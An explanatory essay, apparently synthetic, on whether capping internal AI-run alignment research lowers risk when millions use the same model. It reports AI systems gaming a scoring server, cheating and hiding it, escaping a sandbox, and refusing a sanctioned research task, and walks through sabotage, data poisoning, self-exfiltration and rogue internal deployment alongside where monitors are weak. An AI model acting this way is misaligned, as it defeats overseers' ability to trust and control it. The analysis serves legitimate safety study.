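# Does limiting internal alignment research with an AI model reduce risk when millions already use the same model?

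## The question and the terms it needs

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Companies that build the most capable models have begun to give parts of this work to those models. This creates a risk because a model with aims its developer did not intend would be helping to shape its successor. One cautious response is to run only a few copies of the model on this research, under tight limits. It is hard to judge how much these limits reduce risk when the company already sells the same model to the public.

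Suppose a company sells a model to several million customers, who use it for tasks such as writing letters and building software. Its research managers want to run thousands of copies of the same model around the clock to do alignment research. The safety team proposes running only a dozen copies at a time, each on one well-defined problem, with none starting its next experiment until a person has read the results of the last. This proposal is small in the number of copies, slow in how far they get before a person checks their work, and narrow in the tasks they take on and the systems they can reach.

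An engineer at the meeting thinks the limits would be just for show. Customers start more copies of the model in an hour than the alignment project would use in a year. Some connect it to their own code and accounts and let it work overnight, with less supervision than the safety team would accept. Rival laboratories can also buy access and use it for AI research. If the model has a hidden tendency to deceive or sabotage, the public is already exposed to it, and so is the company, whose programmers use the model all day. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. She thinks that adding a dozen copies, or removing a thousand, would make no detectable difference to the total, and that the limits would delay research meant to make the model safer.

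The safety team answers her that what a copy can access matters more than how many copies there are. A customer's copy can damage what the customer lets it access, but a copy doing alignment research inside the company may be able to alter the model's own weights, the training of its successor, and the tests the company uses to decide whether that successor is safe. Ten million customers' copies together have no such access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast a public chatbot, which cannot run code on the developer's servers or alter its production systems, with a research system built from the same model, which might do both and might also launch training runs. They add that the systems a company uses for research today help determine what its customers get later. One corrupted safety test could therefore matter more than many bad answers to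 customers, since it could let a fault into a model that everyone later uses.

The engineer's numbers and the safety team's point about access can both be true. The engineer and the safety team disagree about whether a dozen copies under those limits would really have such access, and about what the company would do with the model if there were no limits.

### Weights, copies and deployment

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, or retrain it to behave differently, without asking the developer. Customers of a commercial service normally don't receive the weights. They send requests to computers that the developer controls and get text or actions back. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model. Many copies can run at once from one set of weights, so they all share any bad tendency in those weights. How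 a copy can act on that tendency depends on the tools and permissions it has.

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment, and this directly affects the engineer's objection. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use much the same definition. Read strictly, this excludes a model with millions of customers, even if the model also writes its developer's training code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects the word "exclusively" for this reason. It counts a model as internally deployed when the model does privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or infrastructure. Its examples range from generating training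 data to alignment research. The paper argues that, for most concerns, it doesn't matter whether outsiders use the model too. It reserves the term "unreleased" for models that only the developer, or almost only the developer, can use, and treats these as a related but distinct problem, partly because it is hard to assess what such a model could do if stolen.

Their approach suits the case of the dozen copies better. Internal deployment, in this wider sense, means that the company that developed a model uses it for its own work. External deployment means that customers or the public use it, through a product or a programming interface. A model can be deployed both ways at once.

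Privileged access is permission to work with the developer's weights, training runs, training data, code, computing clusters or safety tests. It comes in degrees, and reading old test results takes far less of it than starting a training run. Charnock and colleagues class alignment research as a privileged task, but a copy can do it without privileged access, in a sealed workspace where it can experiment only on a small model that anyone may download. The safety team's reply holds only to the extent that internal copies have access that customers' copies lack, and calling a copy "internal" does not establish that it has such access.

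### Misalignment and misuse

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use a model to cause harm, as when a criminal gets a chatbot's help in breaking into a hospital's network. Misalignment risk is the risk that a model will cause harm by acting against the intentions of its developer and users. For example, a model might, without being asked, quietly weaken a safety test so that its successor will pass.

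The argument that "the model is already everywhere" is persuasive in large part because of misuse, since each new customer may have bad intentions. A smaller alignment project does nothing about those customers. Misuse can also start inside a company. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that employees might misuse a powerful model and thieves might steal it, whether or not the public can use it. Running fewer copies would do little about either danger unless it also reduced the number of people and machines with access to the weights.

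The safety team's case therefore rests on misalignment, where the number of users is a poorer guide to risk because the copies share their weights but differ in what they can access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) places some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI in internal deployment. Its examples are a model that starts running copies of itself inside the company without permission and one that tries to corrupt the training of its successor. The paper argues that such harm could begin there but does not estimate how likely it is. It also mainly concerns the period before a model's release, which is not quite the situation of a company whose model is already on sale.

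### Why companies want AI to do alignment research

The main reason to use AI for alignment research is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems help to build more capable ones. In the other, safe access to capable systems improves people's ability to handle the next generation. If the first loop accelerates while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce, safety work falls behind when it is most needed. He would therefore aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks this is much easier than building a safe superintelligence directly, and that it would help greatly in building one. In an earlier essay, *AI for AI safety*, he imagined such systems handling the whole research cycle, from producing and criticising ideas to choosing,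 running and interpreting experiments.

There are signs that the first loop has already started. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic also warned in a filing for a share sale that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, a warning Zvi Mowshowitz highlighted in *AI #193* in November 2026.

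Carlsmith acknowledges that the plan could fail if the model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims. Such a model might sabotage the research or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even without scheming. Much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to supervise, so automating them could produce safety assessments that look compelling but are catastrophically wrong.

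Experiments close to the safety team's proposal already exist. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising systems cleverer than they are. Each copy had an isolated workspace, a forum for sharing findings, storage for its code and a server that scored its ideas. Two human researchers had spent seven days refining known methods and had recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. The copies reached 97% after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. Some copies also gamed the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the teacher. Staff detected and disqualified such entries.

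The copies ran these experiments on small models with freely available weights. Anthropic's staff then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training infrastructure, and found no statistically significant improvement. This was one early trial of one idea, but it hints at a tension in the safety team's plan, because the work that is safest to hand over may be on models quite unlike the ones that matter.

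A second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), ran five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 in parallel on one measurable failing at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). Each copy had at most 48 hours, and another copy of the model had to approve its code before any training began. The researchers chose such tasks partly because they are comparatively safe to automate, since a benchmark decides whether a fix works and the result depends less on fallible human judgment. Both experiments were small and narrow, but neither was slow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their copies produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so these studies did not try the part of the safety team's proposal that calls for a pause for a human reader after every experiment.

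Other researchers who care about safety want a large project. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by a member of Apollo Research, envisages many thousands of copies working in parallel. He hopes it would be possible to monitor and control them because each would be about as able as one human researcher. The quantity of their thinking would speed up safety work, so a cap of a dozen copies would give up most of the benefit.

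### Marginal risk reduction

The engineer and the safety team are arguing about marginal risk reduction: the expected harm that a restriction removes, with everything else, including public use, held constant. As a subtraction it looks like this:

marginal risk reduction = expected harm (public use + unrestricted internal use) − expected harm (public use + restricted internal use)

Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. The model's total risk includes harms from customers' use that would occur with or without the restriction, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The restriction may therefore reduce risk very little for a very dangerous model and considerably for a model with a modest total risk. Harm that reaches customers through a corrupted successor does not cancel, because it depends on what happened inside the company.

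The answer depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a world without language models as its baseline and defines marginal risk as the risk the models add. The method applies differently to loss of control, which has no baseline of that kind. The dispute over the dozen copies needs a baseline in which the model is already on sale, along with a realistic account of what the company would otherwise do. Running a dozen copies may remove risk if the company would otherwise run thousands with loose supervision, but if it would otherwise do no automated alignment research, the dozen can only add some direct risk, even if their findings do good later.

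Estimating how much harm fewer internal copies would prevent takes three steps. The first is to check whether customers and staff use the same model, since developers may loosen the safeguards or add tools for their own staff. The second is to identify which harms depend on permissions that only the developer can grant. The third is to compare the risks that public use already creates, and how much people have learned about the model from it, with what people have observed when models work inside AI companies. The choice of limits depends on this estimate and on how the limits would affect alignment research, because caps on the number of copies, their speed and their access would each slow it in a different way.

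The remaining option is to restrict the public instead, by delaying the model's release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the blog AI Futures Notes, has a point for each side. A model would need to be more capable to take over from inside the company than after release, which supports the engineer's side. But a model that automates AI research shapes the goals of its successors, so the essay treats internal use as the more promising place to intervene.

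## Is the internal version the same model?

The engineer's objection assumes that customers and staff use the same model. Two versions with the same product name may still differ, because the name covers both a set of weights and the software around them, and a company can change either for its own staff. Testing the assumption means checking whether the two versions have the same weights, safety training, conversation filters and tools, whether they work for equally long without a person stepping in, and whether they became available on the same date.

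Differences between the internal and public versions matter for different reasons. Weights and safety training shape what a model is inclined to do, so if they differ, customers' experience may not apply to the internal version. Filters, tools and long unattended runs affect what a model has the chance to do. If the internal version is used before public release, there is no public experience to draw on.

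### Two ways of separating internal from external use

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues described internal deployment by three features. The system may have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than customers get. Staff or other AI systems have "privileged access" to it, meaning that they can use it in ways that outsiders cannot. The company also gives it a privileged application, such as automating AI research. The paper uses a separate term, "affordances", for what the model itself can reach, such as training data or its successor's weights.

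In January 2026 Kwon and Casper divided this question into configuration, access patterns and applications. Configuration covers safeguards and tools. Access patterns are the ways people and programs reach the model. Customers use a fixed interface that meters and logs their requests, while staff may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to other systems. Applications are the jobs the company gives the model, which may involve sensitive data or the design of the next model.

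The two schemes overlap heavily, and both suggest that internal versions will have looser safeguards. Kwon and Casper point out that a company knows its employees and controls their environment, so it can accept more risk in return for better performance. Stix and colleagues add that safeguards often make a model less capable, and that a company has less reason to invest in them when customers won't see the result. Much of this was conjecture in April 2025, when there was no public evidence of what internal systems could reach. Anthropic has since published long risk reports on its own practice, so most of the examples here are from Anthropic. Its internal versions may not differ from its public ones any more than other companies' do.

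Both schemes were designed for systems that only the developer uses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also covers a developer's use of a model already on sale, if the internal version has greater capabilities, wider access or fewer filters. That is closer to the engineer's case, and applying it means comparing the two versions feature by feature.

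### Weights

The comparison fails when a company keeps a model for itself. Anthropic disclosed one such model, which it called Model 2, in a risk report published on 14 August 2026 that covered events up to 15 July. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily, alongside the released model Mythos 5, for coding, generating data and autonomous tasks. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and tests but does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

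Anthropic described Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks. On the company's general index of capability, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher, with wide error bars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). CoBench, a test closer to the work that concerns the safety team, measures how often a model can find the root cause of past problems inside Anthropic whose solutions are known, excluding those an earlier model could handle reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mowshowitz, who reviews these results in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), equates the gap on the general index with about a month of progress, but guesses that the index understates Model 2's lead.

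Nobody outside Anthropic had any experience with Model 2, and the company had not run the full set of tests it runs before a public release. It held a shorter review before internal use, mostly discussions among senior people and other stakeholders, and started with a limited rollout in places with better controls. Mowshowitz notes that the evidence for such a review comes mainly from earlier snapshots of the model. The weights that staff begin to use are therefore not quite the ones the company tested.

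Customers' use of related models still provides some evidence about Model 2. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, argued that the company's earlier models had been widely used without showing the warning signs it would expect from a model with dangerous goals of its own. This suggests that Anthropic's training tends not to produce such goals. But the company gave this argument less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was further ahead of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier releases had been of theirs. By the same reasoning, experience with released models should be more reassuring about Model 2 than it was about Mythos Preview, since Anthropic judged the step to be smaller, but less reassuring than if millions of people had used Model 2 itself.

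The internal and public versions of a model can also have different weights under the same name. Kwon and Casper observe that a company may keep retraining an internal system on its own data, without the fixed versions that customers expect. Alignment researchers sometimes change a model on purpose. In one experiment, Anthropic took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to pursue high scores by any means. The altered model cheated more when it could identify a score or a grader, and often tried to hide the cheating if it expected someone to check. It still seemed well behaved on tasks with no such score. Customers would not have predicted this mix of behavior from their long experience with the ordinary Opus 4.8.

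### Safety training and "helpful-only" variants

Developers train their public models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. A helpful-only variant does not refuse, so it tries to do whatever its user asks. Companies keep these variants from the public because anyone could misuse them, but their researchers need them to test what a model can do. If a model refuses to answer a question about a virus, its developer cannot tell whether it could have answered.

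Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview mentions helpful-only snapshots that existed alongside the standard model during training. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic used one in a virology trial, which compared people helped by this snapshot with people helped by Opus 4.6 and people who had no AI help. Anthropic also used helpful-only variants to test how well the model could assist an influence operation.

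The clearest danger of a helpful-only variant is misuse, because it would not refuse a malicious employee's requests. It is less certain whether the variant also raises the risk of misalignment, since a model that obeys harmful instructions does not necessarily act against its users' wishes. But removing part of a model's training could also change its other behavior, and customers' conversations with the standard model would not reveal those changes.

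Some alignment research looks harmful out of context, so a model may refuse to help with it. For a controlled experiment, Anthropic once asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to refine known methods but not to invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later. A research manager who runs into such refusals has a reason to give the job to a version without them, and the safety team would then be supervising a version that no customer has used.

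### Filters, and who counts as external

Two versions of a model can have the same weights and training but different filters. These separate programs, also called classifiers, read a conversation and can block it even when the model would have answered. Anthropic (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and the company offers it only to a small number of trusted partners.

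Filters limit what anyone can learn from public use. If they stop a customer's cybersecurity task at the outset, nobody sees how the model would have behaved halfway through it. This gap matters because Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but said it raised the estimate to reflect uncertainty. Millions of conversations with Fable 5 could do little to reduce that uncertainty.

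The August report also covered contractors whom Anthropic pays, through outside vendors, to rate and test its models. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms the contractors used. The system treated the contractors' traffic as internal use, so it neither blocked suspicious messages nor recorded them for review. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to both The Next Web and Mowshowitz. The vendors vetted these people, and Anthropic later judged many vendors unable to screen out dangerous ones.

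When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have served good or bad ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that it probably had more gaps of this kind than it had thought, and it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

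The engineer could cite this episode as some support, since tens of thousands of outsiders used a version with fewer safeguards than the public one and the company found no sign of disaster. But nobody was reviewing their use at the time, so it could not reassure anyone while it was happening. The episode is also evidence only about misuse. Filters against weapons advice would not stop a model from sabotaging research, so their absence did not test whether a model would try.

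In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, again without its biological filters. The public could not use that model at all. Anthropic cut off the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

"External" can therefore mean a member of the public with the full set of filters, a trusted partner with some of them lifted, or a contractor whom the software classifies as an employee. The engineer has to specify which she means. The safety team has to be as careful with "internal", because looser filters do not always mean looser supervision. Anthropic runs automated monitors over the work that models do for most of its staff to detect deception, sabotage and attempts to weaken security, and its researchers read about 50 of the most worrying sessions each week.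 Those monitors do not cover everything, but unlike a filter for biology questions, they are aimed at misalignment.

### Length of run and tools

A model has few chances to go far wrong unnoticed when a person reads every answer before asking the next question. In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would worry more if models routinely did large technical jobs with very little oversight. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview both with and without frequent human involvement, and the model could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability.

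Long runs can bring out behaviour that short ones do not. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around an obstacle to finishing its task. A model rarely meets such an obstacle when answering a single question, but it may meet several when working overnight. The contractors' 133 million exchanges were mostly in short conversations, so they are weak evidence about how a model behaves when left alone for a day. Customers' overnight runs are better evidence if someone examines what happened.

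The safety team's proposal supports the engineer's case on this check. Each of the dozen copies would stop after one experiment and wait for a person, so it might work unattended for less time than many customers' copies do. The research managers' alternative, thousands of copies running around the clock, would be much harder to compare with ordinary public use.

Two otherwise identical versions of a model can differ in the tools they have. Stix and colleagues sort a system's permissions into three loose groups: reading information and using resources, creating new code or other tools, and taking actions, such as changing a dataset without waiting for approval. Customers can grant all three, but only over their own systems.

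Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls, the settings for who is allowed to use what. But it acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things covered by its risk assessment, and that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the main routes to harm. Public use of a model with the same weights would still have provided evidence about whether it was inclined to try such things, but much less about the damage it would do if it tried.

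The difference in tools can also favour the internal version, for example when a copy works in a sealed workspace. The two versions then fail the check, but the safety team gains nothing from that failure.

### Date of availability

A model can have no public record because its developer has not released it yet. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. By late March the company was testing the model with selected customers, which it confirmed after a leak (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). It announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, and gave access to a few partners working on cybersecurity. It withheld general access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, which would have helped attackers.

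By then, Anthropic staff were using Mythos Preview widely, including for research, model training, security and the safeguards for other products. So few outsiders had the model that Anthropic left harm from external use out of its risk assessment. An engineer at Anthropic that April therefore could not have argued that the public was already exposed to the same model.

The length of this gap varies. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only about three weeks, though OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Safety testing, cost or a government's request can extend the wait. By the time a model is released, the company may have given its researchers the next one. At the engineer's company, the alignment project might be using an unreleased model while millions of customers use the previous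 one.

If any check fails, public use is weaker evidence about the internal version, and the objection weakens to the same degree. A missing biology filter makes little difference to the risk of sabotage, but different weights or training can undermine the whole comparison. If the dozen copies have the same weights and safety training as the customers' copies, the engineer can fairly say that the public is already exposed to the model's bad tendencies. The safety team's case then depends on what the internal copies, with those tendencies, could do with the access the company gives them.

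## Which harms need access that only the developer can give

If an internal copy of a model and a customer's copy have the same bad tendencies, any difference in the danger they pose comes from what each can access. Comparing them requires a list of possible harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes eight risk pathways, and Anthropic has used much the same list in its later assessments.

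A risk pathway begins when a model acts against its developer's wishes and ends, perhaps much later, in serious harm. None of the eight initial behaviours is a catastrophe in itself. For example, tampering with a safety experiment causes no immediate injury, but it may lead the company to trust a more capable model that it should have retrained. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour to come through these pathways or very similar ones. The list does not cover deliberate misuse by people.

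### The eight pathways

In diffuse sandbagging, a model repeatedly does its developer's safety research slightly badly, for example by writing buggy code, reporting made-up data or spending days on an unpromising idea. Each of these would be easy and would look like an ordinary mistake, but Anthropic thinks a model would have to do them very often to cause a catastrophe. The model only needs to be given research work that people at the company will rely on, and it needs no special permission. Some customers also do safety research, for example at universities, and their copies of the model could sandbag that research but not the developer's.

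Targeted undermining takes fewer actions but more skill. The model alters a few important experiments to produce wrong results, or plants a serious bug in the software that runs them. This requires access to important experiments, and the model could do the most damage with access to the tests the company uses to judge its next model. A customer's copy has access to neither. Anthropic considers this hard to do, because the model would have to find an important opportunity where nobody was likely to notice, and because the company's researchers try not to rely too much on a single result.

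A code backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets an intruder in later. In Anthropic's scenario, a model plants one in the company's software for a future misaligned model to find. The model needs permission to change that software, and customers' copies of the model don't have it. Those copies could plant weaknesses in their own users' software, and the developer might install some of that software, but this route is much less direct.

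A model that helps to write or edit training data could poison it, so that its successor pursues an unwanted aim in certain situations. Anthropic does not count it as poisoning when a new model picks up traits from an older model's writing in the ordinary way, since the older model need not have done anything wrong. Customers' copies have a little of the access needed to poison training data. Anthropic trains its models partly on public web pages and partly on text that other models generate, so something a customer's copy posted online could end up in a successor's training. But the copy could not control how much of its text the company used, or for what. A copy working inside the data pipeline has a far better opportunity, although Anthropic thinks that even there one session could not produce enough data to poison a successor.

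Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights, or another model's, to computers outside the developer's control. It then has to keep itself running there and pay for or steal more computing power. To begin, it needs a way to reach the weights and send them out, which a customer's copy doesn't have.

In a rogue internal deployment, a copy of the model runs on the developer's own computers without the developer's knowledge or permission. It might have its own chips, or it might use a specially privileged connection to a service the company runs. A customer's copy can start more copies, but only through the ordinary service. Anthropic counts a case as a rogue internal deployment only if the copy lasts more than a few days, and treats shorter episodes as a form of targeted undermining.

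The other two pathways need access that someone other than the developer grants. A model could undermine research at another company that trains advanced AI, or distort the information that reaches decision-makers in a major government. The rival or government must first be a customer, and a dozen copies in the developer's own laboratory are not involved. Anthropic assesses both pathways for models on general release, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but left them out for Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use. Its terms forbid rivals from using its tools to build competing models. Anthropic thinks governments account for a large majority of the risk that remains when use at leading AI companies is excluded.

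| Pathway | Access it needs | Does a customer's copy have it? | Does a research copy in a sealed workspace have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Research work the developer will rely on | No, only outsiders' safety research | Yes |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Experiments or safety tests that matter | No, only outsiders' experiments | Yes, for its own experiments |
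| Code backdoors | Permission to change the developer's software | No | No |
| Poisoned training data | A part in writing or editing the data | Barely, through public text | Only if the company trains on what it produces |
| Self-exfiltration | A route to the weights and a route out | No | No |
| Rogue internal deployment | The means to start copies on the developer's computers | No | No |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | A role in a rival's research | Yes, if the rival is a customer | No |
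| Undermining government decisions | A role in a government's work | Yes, if the government is a customer | No |

The last column assumes that the model's workspace stays isolated, which isn't guaranteed. When an outside partner tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its isolated workspace to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

Six of the eight pathways mainly need access that the developer hands out. This count favors the safety team's case a little because the list grew out of an earlier pilot report, in which Anthropic (2025) concentrated on its own use of the model and on use inside a major government, where it thought the model would probably have its most powerful access. A list that started from what millions of customers do would have looked different. Mowshowitz also doubts that eight examples can represent every danger. Anthropic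 chose them and then explained how it had dealt with each, so he thinks they reveal little about how it would handle a danger it had not foreseen. He adds that a model can damage a company's training process as a by-product of some other goal, without the deliberate malice that many of the pathways seem to involve.

Even so, Anthropic has reasons to expect a substantial share of the risk to come from its own use of its models. It is likely to give a model powerful permissions earlier than its customers do. A model used inside Anthropic is also closer to large amounts of computing power, and its sabotage could do more to change the course of AI development. The company also suspects that such a model is more likely to encounter questions about the model's own survival. These reasons are not based on measurements, but the points about permissions, computing power and influence would apply to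 any company that trains such models.

### How far limited access reassured Anthropic

Anthropic acknowledged that limited permissions alone could not rule out any of the six internal pathways for Mythos Preview. That conclusion covered all of the company's work with the model combined. Access may have varied between projects, and a small project with its own permissions might give the model very little.

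Outsiders can't easily check which systems the model can reach. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents that the company had not fully answered a question about this.

Since it could not rely on limited access, Anthropic considered how likely the model was to try each kind of harm, and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It then graded each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. A weak grade means that the reason adds little to the company's confidence, not that the harm is likely. The grades below for the six internal pathways come from the April assessment of Mythos Preview. Those for other developers and governments come from the June assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5.

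| Pathway | The model is unlikely to try | Monitoring and review | Other reasons for reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging | Moderate | Weak | Staff do not fully trust its work: moderate. Training rewards good work on similar tasks: weak |
| Targeted undermining | Moderate | Moderate | Staff do not fully trust its work: weak |
| Code backdoors | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary security tools: moderate |
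| Poisoned training data | Moderate | Weak | Better safeguards in future: weak |
| Self-exfiltration | Moderate | Weak | Limited harm if it succeeds: moderate. Protection of the weights and related measures: weak |
| Rogue internal deployment | Weak | Weak | Unlikely to use the deployment for harm: moderate. Staff may notice the use of chips: weak |
| Other AI developers | Moderate | Weak | Limited use by rivals: moderate |
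| Governments | Moderate | Weak | Restricted access: moderate |

None of these grades is strong. When Anthropic assessed the less capable Opus 4.6 in February, it gave strong grades to the model's lack of inclination to sandbag diffusely, poison training data or distort government decisions. By June, each of those grades had fallen to moderate.

Rogue internal deployment has the weakest set of grades. Anthropic had found no hidden goals that would lead Mythos Preview to seek power in this way, but it thought the model might conceivably start an unauthorised copy just to get past an obstacle in its task. Even one such copy could have serious consequences. The moderate grade rests on the narrower point that the company had no evidence the model would go on to use such a copy for harm.

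Much of the reassurance about diffuse sandbagging comes from people checking the model's work. Anthropic did not rely on the model without human review in any critical part of its research. It therefore thought sandbagging was unlikely to lead staff to a fundamentally wrong conclusion, or to make an experiment take more than four times as long, on a project that was somebody's main priority. A fourfold delay would still be a serious setback for a safety team with little time. Anthropic also expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable and people check them less.

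Restricted access reduces risk more outside Anthropic than inside it. Anthropic gave it a moderate grade for governments because it expects them to adopt AI cautiously and to give a model fewer permissions than Anthropic does. These limits, set by the customer, make the customer's copy safer.

### Greenblatt's three clusters

Anthropic's list mixes what a model does with where it does it. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, by Ryan Greenblatt, separates the two more cleanly. Redwood Research works on AI control, or preventing AI systems from causing a catastrophe even if they try to defeat the safeguards around them. Greenblatt sorts threats from misaligned AI into three clusters.

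One group of harms comes from breaking the company's internal security rules, which he calls invariants because they should always hold. For example, a company may have a rule that it monitors every AI agent it uses, or that its models never run on outside computers. This group includes rogue internal deployment, self-exfiltration, large undeclared training runs, and interference with experiments the model isn't authorized to touch. If a model breaks the most important of these rules, there may be nothing left to constrain it.

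Another cluster is sabotage of important work, where the model stays within the security rules but does its job badly or in a way that serves some aim of its own. The work might be alignment research or training the next model, but Greenblatt also includes jobs that a developer's customers might do, such as biodefence and weapons development. This cluster includes both kinds of undermining on Anthropic's list, as well as poisoned training data.

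His remaining cluster covers side effects, which are harms a model causes other than through its work. It might persuade people to disregard a safety concern, hack into another organisation, or earn money and spend it on something dangerous.

Greenblatt argues that a model can break internal security rules only in internal use, or in use that is privileged in some other way. This is nearly true by definition, since the rules concern the company's own systems. If a customer's copy attacked the company from outside, with no special permission, he would class the attack as a side effect. The claim still supports the safety team's point that no number of ordinary customers' copies gives the model internal permissions. Use outside the company can also be privileged, because a company may give a contractor or close partner permissions that ordinary customers lack.

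The engineer's numbers matter most for side effects. A customer's copy can manipulate someone or break into a website about as well as an internal copy with the same tools, and there are vastly more customers' copies. Anthropic's eight pathways hardly cover these harms. Greenblatt puts terrorism and outright hacking at the bottom of his priorities, but only because he thinks they are probably easy to prevent with reasonably good monitoring. A customer who leaves a copy running overnight may not be monitoring it that well.

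Greenblatt puts rogue internal deployment first on his list, getting useful work out of AI systems without sabotage second, and self-exfiltration third. He ranks self-exfiltration below rogue internal deployment because an escaped model would lose its internal permissions and have to find its own computers. It would probably have far fewer than the leading companies, so anyone with a similar model and more chips could outpace it.

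A rogue copy inside the company might keep and extend those permissions. In the worst case, it could alter any experiment or training run in the data centre. Greenblatt imagines one that uses a quarter of the company's computing power without anyone noticing while it tampers with whatever it likes. He thinks it would then effectively control the company's core operations. It could sabotage all the alignment research at once and interfere with the safety methods the company applies to its other models.

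He is imagining a time when AI systems already run most AI research and people have lost track of much of what the chips are doing. Even then, he thinks it is quite unclear whether a rogue deployment on this scale is feasible. His ranking also assumes a developer that is willing to pause for about six months for safety. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, he might rank self-exfiltration above getting useful work from AI, because an escaped model could make a long pause unworkable.

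### Why selling access does not give out the weights

A customer's copy and an internal copy both run on the developer's computers from the same weights, so it may seem odd that only the internal copy could be in a position to steal those weights.

When a customer's text arrives, software on the developer's machines turns it into numbers, combines them with the weights to choose the next fragment of the answer, and repeats this until the answer is complete. The software sends back only the answer. The calculation uses the weights at every step, but the model cannot read them out, just as people cannot list the connections between their brain cells.

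When a copy of the model uses a tool to open a file or run a program, it writes a request as text, and other software carries it out. For a customer's copy, that software usually runs on the customer's own machine or in a workspace set aside for the customer, neither of which holds the weights. Inside the company, the software may run on machines that can reach the weights. Access depends on the software's permissions, so an internal copy whose tools work only in a sealed workspace has no more access to the weights than a customer's copy does.

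Customers can still collect a large number of a model's answers and use them to train another model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. The imitation may have many of the original's abilities and some of its habits, but its weights are different. Some developers also let customers retrain a model through the interface, but the new weights normally stay on the developer's machines.

The developer loses control of a model once someone else has its weights. While customers use the model through the developer's service, the developer can log requests, add a filter or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computers. Anthropic points out that self-exfiltration could lead to misuse even if the escaped model achieved nothing by itself, because criminals might steal the weights from wherever the model had put them. Ordinary use of the service, even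 by millions of customers, doesn't give criminals this opportunity.

### If the weights are already out

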